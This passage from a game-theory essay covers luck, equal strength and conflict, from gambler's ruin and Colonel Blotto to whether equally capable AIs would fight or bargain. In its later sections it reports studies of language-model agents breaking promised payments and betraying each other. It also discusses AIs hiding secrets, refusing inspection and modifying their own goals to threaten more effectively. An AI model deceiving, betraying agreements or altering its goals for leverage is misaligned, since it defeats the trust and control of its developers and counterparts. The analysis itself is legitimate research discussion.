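The results extend to more players. *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM* (Diaconis and Ethier, 2020) analyzes a game in which three players start with 100 units each, and in each round two of them, chosen at random, toss a coin for one unit. On average, the first player goes broke after 10,000 rounds, and one player has everything after 30,000. Each player's chance of winning is still its share of the units. The paper also applies the model to the last three players in the 2019 World Series of Poker. Hossein Ensan, who won,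 held about 63% of the chips, which gave him the same chance of winning in the model.

A small edge matters more when players start with a lot of money compared with the size of each bet. If two players bet one unit per toss, a player who wins 51% of the tosses ends up with all the money 60% of the time when both start with 10 units, 88% with 50 and 98% with 100. At American roulette, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38, so someone who starts with 50 units and bets one at a time has only about a 0.5% chance of doubling them before going broke.

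The University of Pittsburgh puts the average length of that roulette game at about 940 bets, against 2,500 for a fair one. In *Stochastic Ordering Results on the Duration of the Gambler's Ruin Game*, Hsiau and Yao (2024) proved that, with equal stakes, the game tends to last longer the closer the odds are to even. Equal opponents can therefore expect the longest games, though these still end.

### Fixed-length matches and play to elimination

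Bets in poker vary in size, but the argument about average holdings works for any fair game. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007), in *A Near-Optimal Strategy for a Heads-Up No-Limit Texas Hold'em Poker Tournament*, studied the last stage of a small online tournament, with 8,000 chips in play and forced bets of 300 and 600. They computed a strategy that, on every hand, either folds or bets everything. It guarantees a player a chance of winning the tournament that is within about one percentage point of the player's share of the chips, and at most 1.4 points below what a perfect strategy guarantees.

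With so few chips compared with the forced bets, skill counts for little. Betting everything on every hand guarantees a chance of winning within 5.3 percentage points of the best possible. *Playing head to head Texas Hold'em* (2010) describes a similar theorem, that a weak player with a simple strategy can keep a fixed chance of winning against anyone. It contrasts this with chess, where the weak player would have no hope.

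In real tournaments, how often players win roughly matches their share of the chips. *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) reports a test on World Poker Tour final tables, in which players with few chips won somewhat less often than their share and players with many chips somewhat more often. Some of the players with many chips were probably better players.

The better player wins more often in play to elimination than in a fixed-length match with the same average number of rounds. If each player starts with 50 units and bets one per toss, a player with a 51% chance of winning each toss wins 88% of the time, in an average of about 1,900 tosses. In a match of exactly 1,900 tosses, that player would finish ahead about 81% of the time. Elimination does better because one-sided games end early and close ones continue.

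That advantage disappears if the players start with too few chips. If two no-limit programs start with 100 bb each and their results have a standard deviation of 13 bb per hand, one of them would be eliminated after only about (100/13)², or 60, hands. The real number would be somewhat higher, because a player who is short of chips can't lose as much per hand. A program with an edge of 50 mbb per hand would win little more than 51% of these matches, compared with 89% of 100,000-hand matches.

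Play to elimination also works only if both sides keep risking something. Miltersen and Sørensen point out that their tournament would never end if both players folded every hand, because the forced bets would pass back and forth. Perfect players would not do this, since each can secure a good chance of winning by betting. But the forced bets in that tournament were large. In a game like Stratego, where players lose nothing by waiting, two equal players may never take the risks that would eliminate one of them.

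### Luck shared by every contest

All these calculations assume that the contests are independent. If the same piece of luck affects every contest, playing more of them does not average it out.

This happened by accident in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, when the organisers ran extra matches to separate the four best no-limit programs. Waugh (2016) explained in *ACPC 2016* that the random seeds were in the wrong format, so every extra match used the same sequence of cards. The "effective sample size" between the top programs was therefore, in a sense, only two. UC San Diego's *Carnegie Mellon "Baby Tartanian8" Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* reports that Baby Tartanian8, which originally placed third in that category, came first after the organisers reran the matches properly.

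If every pair of contests has a correlation of ρ, *n* contests give as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 contests give about as much information as nine independent ones, and no number of contests gives more than ten independent ones would.

Shared luck can also break the stalemate under the 60% rule. Suppose a single coin toss before the start gives one side a 65% chance of winning each contest. The toss might decide, for instance, which side discovers a flaw in the other's defences. The sides are still equal before the toss, because either could win it. But the side that wins it will reach 60% of the wins about seven times in eight over 100 contests, and almost always over 1,000.

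### Early gains that compound

Early luck can have the same effect if each win makes the next one more likely. A standard model is the Pólya urn, which starts with one white and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If a white draw counts as a win for one side and a black draw as a win for the other, each win raises that side's chance of winning again.

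After 100 draws, every score from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely. An exact tie therefore happens about 1% of the time instead of 8%, and one side has at least 60% of the wins about 81% of the time instead of 5.7%. Each draw matters less as the urn fills, so the share settles at a level that mostly reflects the first few draws. Starting with more balls weakens the effect. With ten of each colour, one side reaches 60% a little over 40% of the time.

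Wealth can concentrate even when winning doesn't improve the odds. In the yard-sale model of an economy, two people repeatedly toss a fair coin for a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth. The poorer person never goes broke, because the bets shrink with their wealth, but in the long run one of the two has nearly everything.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies compounding to countries with advanced AI. If two economies grow at the same steady exponential rate, the ratio between them stays the same. If AI makes growth speed up as an economy gets larger, the ratio grows. In the essay's simplest model, an economy of starting size *Y*₀ has size *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*) at time *t*, where *k* is a constant. If one economy starts 10% larger than another, it is 22% larger by the time the smaller one has doubled, and 11 times as large by the time the smaller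 one has grown tenfold.

The essay treats this as speculative and notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. It also raises two objections to the simple model. Countries that trade grow together, so one with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others combined, and countries that are behind can copy the leader's technology, which is easier than inventing it. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that copying would be fast enough, because ideas would still leak at roughly the normal human pace even if the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed.

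A lead may not grow at all if something in the game helps the side that is behind. In professional basketball, a team that scores gives the ball to its opponent, and the team that is behind scores at a slightly higher rate than the team that is ahead. If the two teams' scores were independent, the typical final gap would be about 20 points. Clauset and colleagues found a gap of 13, even though some teams were stronger than others, which would tend to widen the gap.

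Suppose the lead in a series of coin-toss contests also shrinks by 2% before each new contest. Its standard deviation then settles at about five wins, rather than the 100 it would otherwise reach after 10,000 contests. One side would almost never get far enough ahead to win decisively.

### Losses that someone replaces

The gambler's ruin also depends on players having to stop once their money is gone. Some poker tests of language models remove that condition. Softmax gives every player the same stack at the start of each hand, so nobody goes broke and the total winnings behave like those of a fixed series of contests. In a hobby test described in *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played 15 matches of 1,000 hands each, with 368 rebuys, or about 25 per match. Without the rebuys, many of those matches would presumably have ended early.

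A game with fair bets can still favor one side if only that side can replace its losses. University of Leeds' *Gambler's ruin* shows that a player betting against a casino with unlimited money is certain to go broke eventually, even if every bet is fair. The formula for unequal stakes gives the same result, because the player's share of the total money approaches zero as the casino's money grows without limit.

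Ruin can take a very long time, though. A player who starts with 50 units and bets one at a time still has a 38% chance of being in the game after 10,000 fair bets, and a 4% chance after a million. Meyer notes in *Gamblers time to win* (2012) that the expected time until ruin is infinite, because a few games last so long that the average length never settles. Two sides that are equal in every round can therefore look deadlocked for most of a long contest, even though only one of them can be ruined.

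## Secret choices in models of armed conflict

Unlike players in the gambler's ruin, commanders make decisions after the contest begins, and they try to hide them. The simplest model of this is the Colonel Blotto game, in which both sides secretly assign forces to battlefields and the larger force takes each one. Even when both sides have the same forces and choose equally well, one of them often wins by luck.

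### Colonel Blotto

The Colonel Blotto game is older than the minimax theorem. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) traces it to Émile Borel, who described it in 1921 and solved it for equal forces on three equally valuable fields. Gross and Wagner's 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force popularised the name and dealt with unequal forces on two fields. Progress was slow until *The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) solved it for unequal forces on three or more equally valuable fields. Researchers now use versions of the game to study cybersecurity, patrols against smugglers and election campaigns.

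On two fields, equal forces always draw, because if one side has more units on the northern field, the other must have more on the southern one. With a third field, a side can give up one and take the other two.

Suppose each side has six units, which it cannot split, and three fields to send them to. Whoever takes more fields wins. No fixed plan is safe against an enemy who knows it, because the enemy can ignore the field with the most units and outnumber the other two groups by one unit each. The largest group has at least two units, so the other two have at most four between them, and the enemy needs at most six to beat both. For example, 2-2-2 loses to 0-3-3.

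Both sides therefore have to randomise. One equilibrium strategy uses three plans (2-2-2, 1-1-4 and 0-3-3) and assigns the numbers to the fields in random order. The table gives the result for the side using the plan in each row:

| | Enemy plays 2-2-2 | Enemy plays 1-1-4 | Enemy plays 0-3-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2 | Draw | Win | Loss |
| 1-1-4 | Loss | Draw | Win 2/3, loss 1/3 |
| 0-3-3 | Win | Win 1/3, loss 2/3 | Draw |

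When 1-1-4 meets 0-3-3, the result depends on which field the second side leaves empty. If the first side's four units are there, the second side's groups of three take the other two fields. Otherwise the first side wins two fields, because a single unit takes the empty one and the four units beat a group of three.

The plans beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, but not equally often. If their probabilities are *a*, *b* and *c*, in the order of the table, an enemy who always plays 2-2-2 averages *b* − *c*, and one who always plays 1-1-4 averages *c*/3 − *a*. Both averages are zero only if *b* = *c* and *a* = *c*/3, which makes the probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7.

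No other plan beats this mixture. On any given field, the strategy places zero, two or four units with probability 1/7 each, and one or three with probability 2/7 each. If an enemy sends *x* units there, where *x* is at most four, the enemy's chance of taking the field minus the chance of losing it is 3(*x* − 2)/7. With six units spread over three fields, these differences add up to 3(6 − 6)/7, which is zero. Sending five or six units to one field does worse, because the difference there cannot exceed 1.

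This calculation counts fields instead of victories, but both counts give the same result when the forces are equal. A side that takes one field must then lose another, so neither side can finish more than one field ahead.

If both sides use the strategy, each averages zero. They draw only when they pick the same plan, which happens with probability (1 + 9 + 9)/49 = 19/49. The other 30/49 of plays, about 61%, have a winner. Neither commander has made a mistake, and an expert who saw both strategies beforehand could not have predicted who would win.

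How often equally strong sides draw also depends on which equilibrium strategies they use. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) derives optimal strategies for every version of the game with equal forces and whole units. With six units and three fields, one optimal strategy is to play 0-2-4 in random order. If both sides do this, their orders can line up in six equally likely ways. One side wins two fields in only two of these, so a third of plays have a winner. If one side uses 0-2-4 and the other uses the three-plan strategy, 4/7 of plays have a winner. As in Kuhn poker, a cautious player loses nothing on average by choosing the strategy that produces fewer winners, but cannot make the opponent choose it too.

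Draws practically never happen if commanders can divide their forces as finely as they like. The two sides then almost never send exactly the same force to a field, so one side wins two of the three.

Chance still affects the result when one army is larger, unless the gap is very large. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) shows that for many army sizes, the larger army's average lead, as a share of the fields, is one minus the ratio of the smaller force to the larger. With nine units against six on three fields, the larger army finishes one field ahead on average. But if it plays 1-3-5 in random order and the smaller army plays 0-2-4, the smaller army still takes two fields one time in six. With nine units against two, the larger army can put three on every field and take them all.

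### Arsenals and air strikes

Attack and defence games need even fewer choices. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 5* (2010) include a game with three guerrilla units, four police units and two arsenals. Suppose the guerrillas win if they outnumber the police at either arsenal. The police can put three units at one arsenal and one at the other, tossing a coin to decide which gets three.

If the guerrillas send all three units to one arsenal, they succeed only if a single police unit guards it. If they split two and one, they succeed only if the pair attacks that arsenal. Either way they have a 50% chance. The guerrillas can guarantee at least 50% by sending all three units together half the time, splitting them the rest of the time, and picking the arsenal at random. The game has no draws, so each side wins half the time when both play optimally.

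At RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, Berkovitz and Dresher studied a longer campaign in *A Game Theory Analysis of Tactical Air War* (1959). At each strike, both commanders divide their aircraft among three tasks. Counter-air missions destroy enemy aircraft, air defence weakens the enemy's counter-air missions, and ground support adds to the final score. A 1960 sequel, *Allocation of Two Types of Aircraft in Tactical Air War*, gives each side bombers, which cannot defend, and fighters, which cannot attack airfields. It concludes that both sides must randomise in the early strikes and should assign all their aircraft to ground support in the last ones.

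The change occurs because the number of aircraft the enemy has left no longer matters after the final strike. Only ground support is worth anything in that strike, so there is nothing to hide. Earlier, a commander who always sent bombers against enemy airfields would meet every fighter the enemy had, while one who never did would free those fighters for other work. Commanders therefore have to guess at the start of the campaign, when a wrong guess leaves them fewer aircraft for every later strike.

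Some models of battle have no secrets. In the equations that Lanchester published in 1916, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other side. Taylor (1970), in *Application of Differential Games to Problems of Military Conflict*, used equations of this type to study which targets each side should fire at. The best plans usually involve no randomness, because the effects of the two sides' choices at any moment add together, so neither side's best choice depends on guessing the other's. Taylor contrasts this with the game Colonel Blotto.

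In the simplest version of the model, the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant. Two armies of 1,000 therefore shrink together until both are gone. An army of 1,100 beats one of 1,000 with about 458 survivors, so a small advantage in size decides the battle without any luck.

Chance matters again if soldiers fall one at a time and every survivor is equally likely to cause the next loss. Whichever army gets ahead by luck is more likely to inflict the next casualty. If each side starts with 1,000 soldiers and they fight to the finish, the winner has about 190 left on average. So a battle between equal armies can have a clear winner even if both commanders can see everything.

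### Would equally capable AIs cancel out?

One might expect little to happen when two sides have equally capable AIs, because whatever one AI attacks the other will defend. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) opens with a caricature of this debate. One character warns that AI will help anyone make bioweapons, another answers that an AI can make a vaccine, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun appears with the line "My good AI will take down your rogue AI". Tabarrok argues that new technology has rarely shifted the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

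Part of the evidence is a graph of death rates in conflict, which has no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply from February 2024, accepts that this hints at some kind of stability but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the offense-defense balance.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive. States do worst in between, when they need many weapons to deter attacks and the wars that do happen are large. In this model, making attacks easier could therefore raise or lower the number of deaths, so a flat death rate is compatible with big changes in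 the balance.

Another argument for stability, made in *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, is that people who fear shifts in the balance make the same mistake as those who predicted that the world would collapse when oil ran short. People adjusted to higher oil prices, and defenders would presumably spend more as attacks became easier. This is a good reason to doubt that defence would collapse permanently, but it is less reassuring about the period before defenders adjust. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that shifts in the balance have a large effect on the risk of war.

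In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study what happens when both sides invest more, which is closer to the case of two equally capable AIs. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment by both sides favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A small calculation illustrates the cyberattack case. Suppose each side runs its own software with 100 flaws. The owner looks for them in order to fix them, and the enemy looks for them in order to break in. Each finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. An attacker needs just one flaw that the owner has missed:

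| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that a given side can break in | Chance that exactly one side can |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 1% | 63% | 47% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| 99% | 63% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 9.5% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 2% |

The two sides are equal in every row. If each finds 1% of the flaws, or 99%, there is nearly an even chance that luck leaves one side able to break into the other's systems while its own are closed. Equal AIs cancel out in this model only when they are extremely thorough. (They also match when each finds half the flaws, but only because both can break in, and then a lot depends on who moves first.)

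The assumption of independence matters because two sides using copies of the same AI would probably search in similar ways and find many of the same flaws. The attacker would then seldom know of a flaw that the owner had missed, which supports the view that equally strong AIs cancel each other out. The owner would still have to install the fix before the attack.

Equally strong AIs may also break even on average without drawing every contest. A defence that is good on average may not be good enough if one failure is fatal. If an AI stops 99% of independent attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63% for 100 attacks and almost 100% for 1,000.

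### What better sensors and predictions can remove

Some of the luck in war comes from ignorance, and highly capable AIs would presumably know more about each other than human commanders do. Suppose a submarine hides in one of ten bays and the enemy can search some of them before the submarine escapes. If the enemy can search five bays, it has a 50% chance of finding the submarine. The chance is 90% with nine bays, and with all ten the enemy is certain to find it.

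However, sensors that work only some of the time can add luck. In the six-unit Colonel Blotto game, an enemy who learns the number of units on a single field can win every time. Against a side that plays 0-2-4, an enemy that sees four units ignores that field and sends three to each of the others. If it sees two, it sends three there and splits its other three between the remaining fields, so one group takes the empty field. If it sees none, it sends one unit there and five to another field. An enemy with the same information can also beat the three-plan strategy every time.

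Now suppose each side has a 10% chance of learning this in time, and that if both succeed, they both make new plans in secret. Exactly one side succeeds 18% of the time, and that side wins. With the three-plan strategy, the share of battles that have a winner rises from 61% to 68%. If each side has a 50% chance of success, the share rises to 81%. It falls back to 62% when the sensors work 99% of the time, because each side nearly always spoils the other's plan. It never falls below 61%, since the two sides still have to choose in secret at the last moment.

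Knowing a side's mixed strategy doesn't reveal its next random choice, which limits how well an opponent can predict its moves. Dalkey made this point about military strategy in *Games and Simulations* (1964), noting that a side playing a minimax strategy could announce it beforehand without reducing its expected gains.

A commander also has to keep the choice hidden for long enough to carry it out, which is harder for an army than for a poker player because orders have to reach units and units take time to move. An AI that watched every road could see the enemy's plan as it developed and respond to it. If both sides could do this, a battle would be less like Colonel Blotto and more like Taylor's attrition models, in which neither side gains from randomising. I suspect faster decisions would make plans easier to hide, by shortening the time between choosing an attack and launching it.

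### Where the comparison with games fails

Every game so far has had rules that both sides know. A minimax calculation needs a complete table of plans and results, and in war nobody has one. Taylor regards the attrition models as too simple to take literally, and Dalkey thought the conclusions of military game theory were hypotheses that needed further testing. Real battles are too rare to test these conclusions properly, and field exercises only imitate battles.

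Changing one rule can alter the role of secrecy. In Colonel Blotto, a force of three always beats a force of two. Paarporn and Marden also discuss contest success functions, which turn the forces each side sends into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Under a simple one, a side that sends *x* units against *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the score is the number of fields won, each side's best plan is then to spread its forces evenly, and it could safely publish this plan. Each side would have an even chance on every field. With three fields, one side would still win at least two, but through luck in the fighting rather than in guessing the other's plan.

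War also isn't usually zero-sum. Dalkey made an exception for tactical situations, but pointed out that both sides can lose disastrously in a general nuclear war. Philip Straffin, whose approach the TU Delft slides discuss, similarly defended zero-sum games for planning small-scale tactics but acknowledged their limits for larger questions of strategy.

Dalkey's paper shows how much the assumed payoffs matter. In the standard argument at the time, each nuclear power could aim at the enemy's weapons or at its cities and industry. Hitting weapons could not prevent catastrophic damage, so each side seemed to do at least as well by aiming at cities, and both would be destroyed. Dalkey instead assumed that each side becomes less willing to accept further damage as the total nears a catastrophic level. In the symmetrical example, both sides then aim 37.5% of their forces at weapons in equilibrium,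 without randomising, and neither suffers critical damage. Dalkey admitted that the payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want.

The same difficulty arises even in a duel between two aircraft. *A medium range air combat game solution by a pilot advisory system* (Shinar, Siegel and Gold, 1989) divides the starting positions into zones where one pilot wins, both die or neither does. Each pilot has to decide whether dying together is better or worse than a draw, and the opponent cannot assume they know the answer. This preference is therefore also hidden information, but unlike those of a poker hand, its probabilities aren't known.

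Real conflicts rarely start with evenly matched sides, and Lanchester's example of 1,100 soldiers against 1,000 shows how much a small difference can matter. Real conflicts also often involve more than two sides. *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) extends the Colonel Blotto game to such cases, and Paarporn and Marden survey work on coalitions and on players who deliberately concede ground.

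An army may do best by staying out of a fight between two others. Suppose there are three armies of 1,000 soldiers, and two of them fight until one is destroyed, with random losses. Chance decides which of the two wins, but the winner has about 190 soldiers left, and the third army could then defeat it while losing fewer than 20 of its own.

### One decisive gamble or many small ones

How much luck matters in a war between equals depends partly on whether they stake everything at once. They are more likely to do so when a single success is enough to win and the loser cannot recover, as with an attack that disables the enemy's ability to retaliate. This fits the results of the *Costs of Anarchy* model, in which a strong offensive advantage makes wars more likely and quicker.

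If an army runs thousands of copies of one AI, they all share the same flaws. The outcome of thousands of seemingly separate fights could then depend on whether the enemy happens to find one flaw. Using different systems on different fronts would spread the risk, but each extra system would also give the enemy another place to look for flaws.

A conflict is more likely to consist of many small gambles when forces are easy to divide, losses are easy to replace, and each side can see how one fight went before committing to the next. A defence that contains each breach also makes this more likely, because an attack that gets through then causes only a local loss. A small advantage in skill or numbers matters more over many small gambles, as it does in a long poker match.

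A weaker side has a good reason to force a single battle, which a stronger side has a good reason to avoid. When six units face nine in Colonel Blotto and both armies use the plans described above, the smaller one has a one in six chance of winning a battle. If they fought 11 such battles with fresh forces and the majority decided the war, its chance of winning the war would be below one in 200. Two sides that start out equal may face these opposing incentives once early luck has put one of them behind.

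## Whether equal AIs would fight or settle

Poker's rules don't let players divide a pot by agreement instead of playing the hand, but rivals in real conflicts can often make such a deal. They also have a reason to, because war destroys things, while a poker hand only moves chips from one player to the other.

### The splits that beat fighting

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight when they know beforehand that both will suffer losses. Suppose two equal sides dispute a prize worth 100. War would give each a 50% chance of winning it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting, whoever won. Each side's expected value from war is 50 − 10 = 40, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 40 to fighting.

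More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, as fractions of the prize. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*A to war, and B prefers giving A any share below *p* + *c*B to war. The range of deals both prefer to war therefore has width *c*A + *c*B, whatever *p* is. If each side's cost were 10% of the prize and A's chance of winning were 70% instead of 50%, the range would run from 60–40 to 80–20. Equal strength therefore affects which deals both sides would accept, but not whether such deals exist.

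There is less room for a deal when fighting does less damage to each side. If each side lost only 1 from the fighting itself, the range of acceptable deals would shrink to between 49–51 and 51–49. AIs that fought with replaceable machines, or with copies of themselves, might have such small losses.

### Attitudes to risk

So far both sides have been neutral about risk, so that an even chance of 100 is worth exactly 50 to them. A side that dislikes risk would accept less than 50 for certain instead of gambling, and a side that likes risk would want more. The table shows what happens if both sides have the same attitude and war costs each of them 10:

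| Certain amount as good as an even chance of 100 | Least each side accepts instead of war | Splits that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (dislikes risk) | 30 | 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 50 (neutral) | 40 | 40–60 to 60–40 |
| 58 (likes risk) | 48 | 48–52 to 52–48 |
| 65 (likes risk a lot) | 55 | None |

Two sides that dislike risk would settle even if war destroyed nothing and used up no resources. Fearon compares a leader who likes the risk of war to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many leaders have been like that, though Hitler may have been. If both sides mostly care about surviving, weapons that make total victory or defeat more likely can encourage a settlement, as long as the weapons don't favour whoever attacks first.

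Poker programs are neutral about risk because their designers have them maximise average winnings, but other AIs might not be. An AI that needed 80 of the 100 to achieve its goal would get nothing useful from an even split, but would have a 50% chance of success in a war. Two such AIs would have no split they could both accept, even if they disliked fighting.

### Hidden facts and reasons to lie

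Even when some deals would leave both sides better off than war, they may fail to agree on one. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. If each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from war and will accept no less, so no split satisfies both. The same happens whenever their two estimates add up to more than 120%. Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must come from facts that only one side knows.

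War can also happen when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose A makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand without knowing whether war would cost B 10 or 40, each equally likely. B would let A take 60 in the first case and 90 in the second. If A demands 60, it gets 60 for certain. If A demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and a war worth 40 to it the other half, for an average of 65. A does better by demanding 90, even though this leads to war half the time.

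Asking B about its costs would not help A, because B would answer "10" in either case. Fearon notes that Russia warned Germany in 1914 that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, a warning the German foreign secretary had dismissed in advance as "blustering". A state can make its warnings more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that can also make war more likely.

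Secrecy about military plans makes this worse. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence and knew how far their own army had improved. They couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

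Mixed strategies also rely on secrecy, as Thomas Schelling noted in *Randomization of threats and promises* (1959). But this kind of secrecy need not prevent a deal. Two commanders with equal forces in Colonel Blotto can hide their plans and still both calculate that their chances are even, so they could settle on that basis.

Hidden facts about strength are the main obstacle to a settlement. Suppose A's AI has found a flaw in B's software that raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. A now expects 80 from war, but B still thinks the odds are even and will give up at most 60. If A reveals the flaw, B will fix it and the odds will be even again. If A demands 80 without explaining why, B can't tell whether A is bluffing.

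Markets for information have a similar problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces it to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that buyers want to check information before paying for it, but once they have checked it, they have it for free.

Equal AIs might have some advantages over states in reaching a settlement. Two copies of the same model would probably draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, which would remove disagreements that come from limited reasoning. AIs could also let each other inspect their code, while governments cannot inspect the minds of each other's leaders. Di Giovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies programs that can see each other's inner workings, and suggests that this transparency might reduce the losses from private information. But it would help only if the AIs were willing to be inspected, and an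 AI with a valuable secret would have a good reason to refuse.

In experiments, current AI agents usually reach a deal despite private information, but slowly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a language model that knew the demand for a product bargained with a model that didn't. The two models agreed 98.9% of the time, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational players. Under the study's assumption about how much delay reduces the value of a deal, this wasted 21% to 34% of what the two could have gained together.

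Equal ability also did not always produce equal shares. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. These negotiators could not attack each other or seize the goods, so their high rate of agreement is weak evidence about whether AIs would settle if they could.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal. Fearon's main example is a shift in power. Suppose A and B dispute an income of 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. Each side has an even chance of winning this year, but from next year A would win 90% of the time. War still costs each side 10.

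If B fights now, it expects half of 300, minus 10, which is 140. If B waits, A will be strong enough next year to leave B with only 10 in total for the last two years. Even if A gave B this year's entire income, B would end up with 110, so B attacks. An even split every year would give each side 150 and suit both better than war, but A cannot bind itself to keep sharing once it is stronger.

Equal AIs might face this problem more often than states do, because AI capabilities change quickly. In Forethought's model of compounding growth, a 10% lead becomes an elevenfold one, which would give the side slightly behind a strong reason to attack early.

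On the other hand, AIs might be able to make promises that states cannot. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts, and neither can do better by submitting a different one. For example, both could submit a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. A player who submitted a more aggressive program would lose the benefits of peace.

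This example is fragile because changing one line of code would start a war, even if the program still behaved the same way. Researchers have since designed programs that reason about what the other will do instead of checking for an exact match in code. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that letting agents simulate each other can make things worse by enabling new threats. If a program can prove that its opponent would give in, it has no reason to offer a fair deal.

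Reading code has also proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better at this, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that they write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. Each side would still need to check that the code it had read was the code the other would run, and nobody can yet verify a commitment by inspecting the weights of a large neural network.

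Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a very capable AI might instead modify its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening. The change would influence others only if they could at least partly observe its goals.

Today's agents often break promises that nothing enforces. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model crossed a small board together, and each often needed the other to pay for some of its moves. On average, the models failed to make 32% of the promised payments, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smallest Qwen model.

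When the models could turn their agreements into code that the game carried out automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language. Two AIs in a real conflict might have no software like the game's to enforce a contract. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners betrayed each other more readily in games played only once, so more capable models may not be more trustworthy.

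### Promises that are too binding

The ability to make binding commitments can itself lead to conflict. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can each commit to a demand before they negotiate. If one commits to taking 50% and the other to taking 70%, they are locked into conflict. Each might even cut off communication so that the other's commitments can't influence it.

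Suppose two equal AIs, with the same prize and costs as before, each secretly commit to demanding either 55 or 45. If both demand 55, they fight and each expects 40. If both demand 45, they split the prize evenly. If their demands differ, each gets what it demanded. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each demands 55 half the time, so they fight a quarter of the time and each averages 47.5. Whether they fight, and how they split the prize if they don't, depends on chance.

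An even split is the obvious settlement, and equal AIs should find it easier to agree on than unequal ones. If both could commit to demanding exactly half, neither would gain by asking for more. This works only if both accept that they are equal and measure the prize in the same way.

Two AIs could come into conflict even if each did what its developers wanted, because they could bargain hard for opposing sides. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that developers cannot safely leave this problem to the AIs, and that developers are better placed to coordinate on it than later systems will be.

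### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes seem impossible to split, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon doubts that such prizes explain many wars, because rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. They can also draw lots, as mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

A coin toss would suit two equal sides well. Like war, it gives each a 50% chance of the whole prize, but it avoids the losses of fighting, so each expects 50 instead of 40. It would also work for the AIs that need 80 of the 100. Luck would still decide the winner, as in poker.

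But the loser of the toss could still go to war and expect 40 instead of nothing, so an indivisible prize is also a problem of binding promises. If equal AIs could bind themselves to the result of a coin toss, they could settle many disputes that states cannot. Much of what they might compete for, such as computing power, is also easy to divide. Control over the next generation of AI is harder to share, although DiGiovanni mentions that two sides could jointly train a successor and bargain over its specification.

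### Standoffs that end by accident

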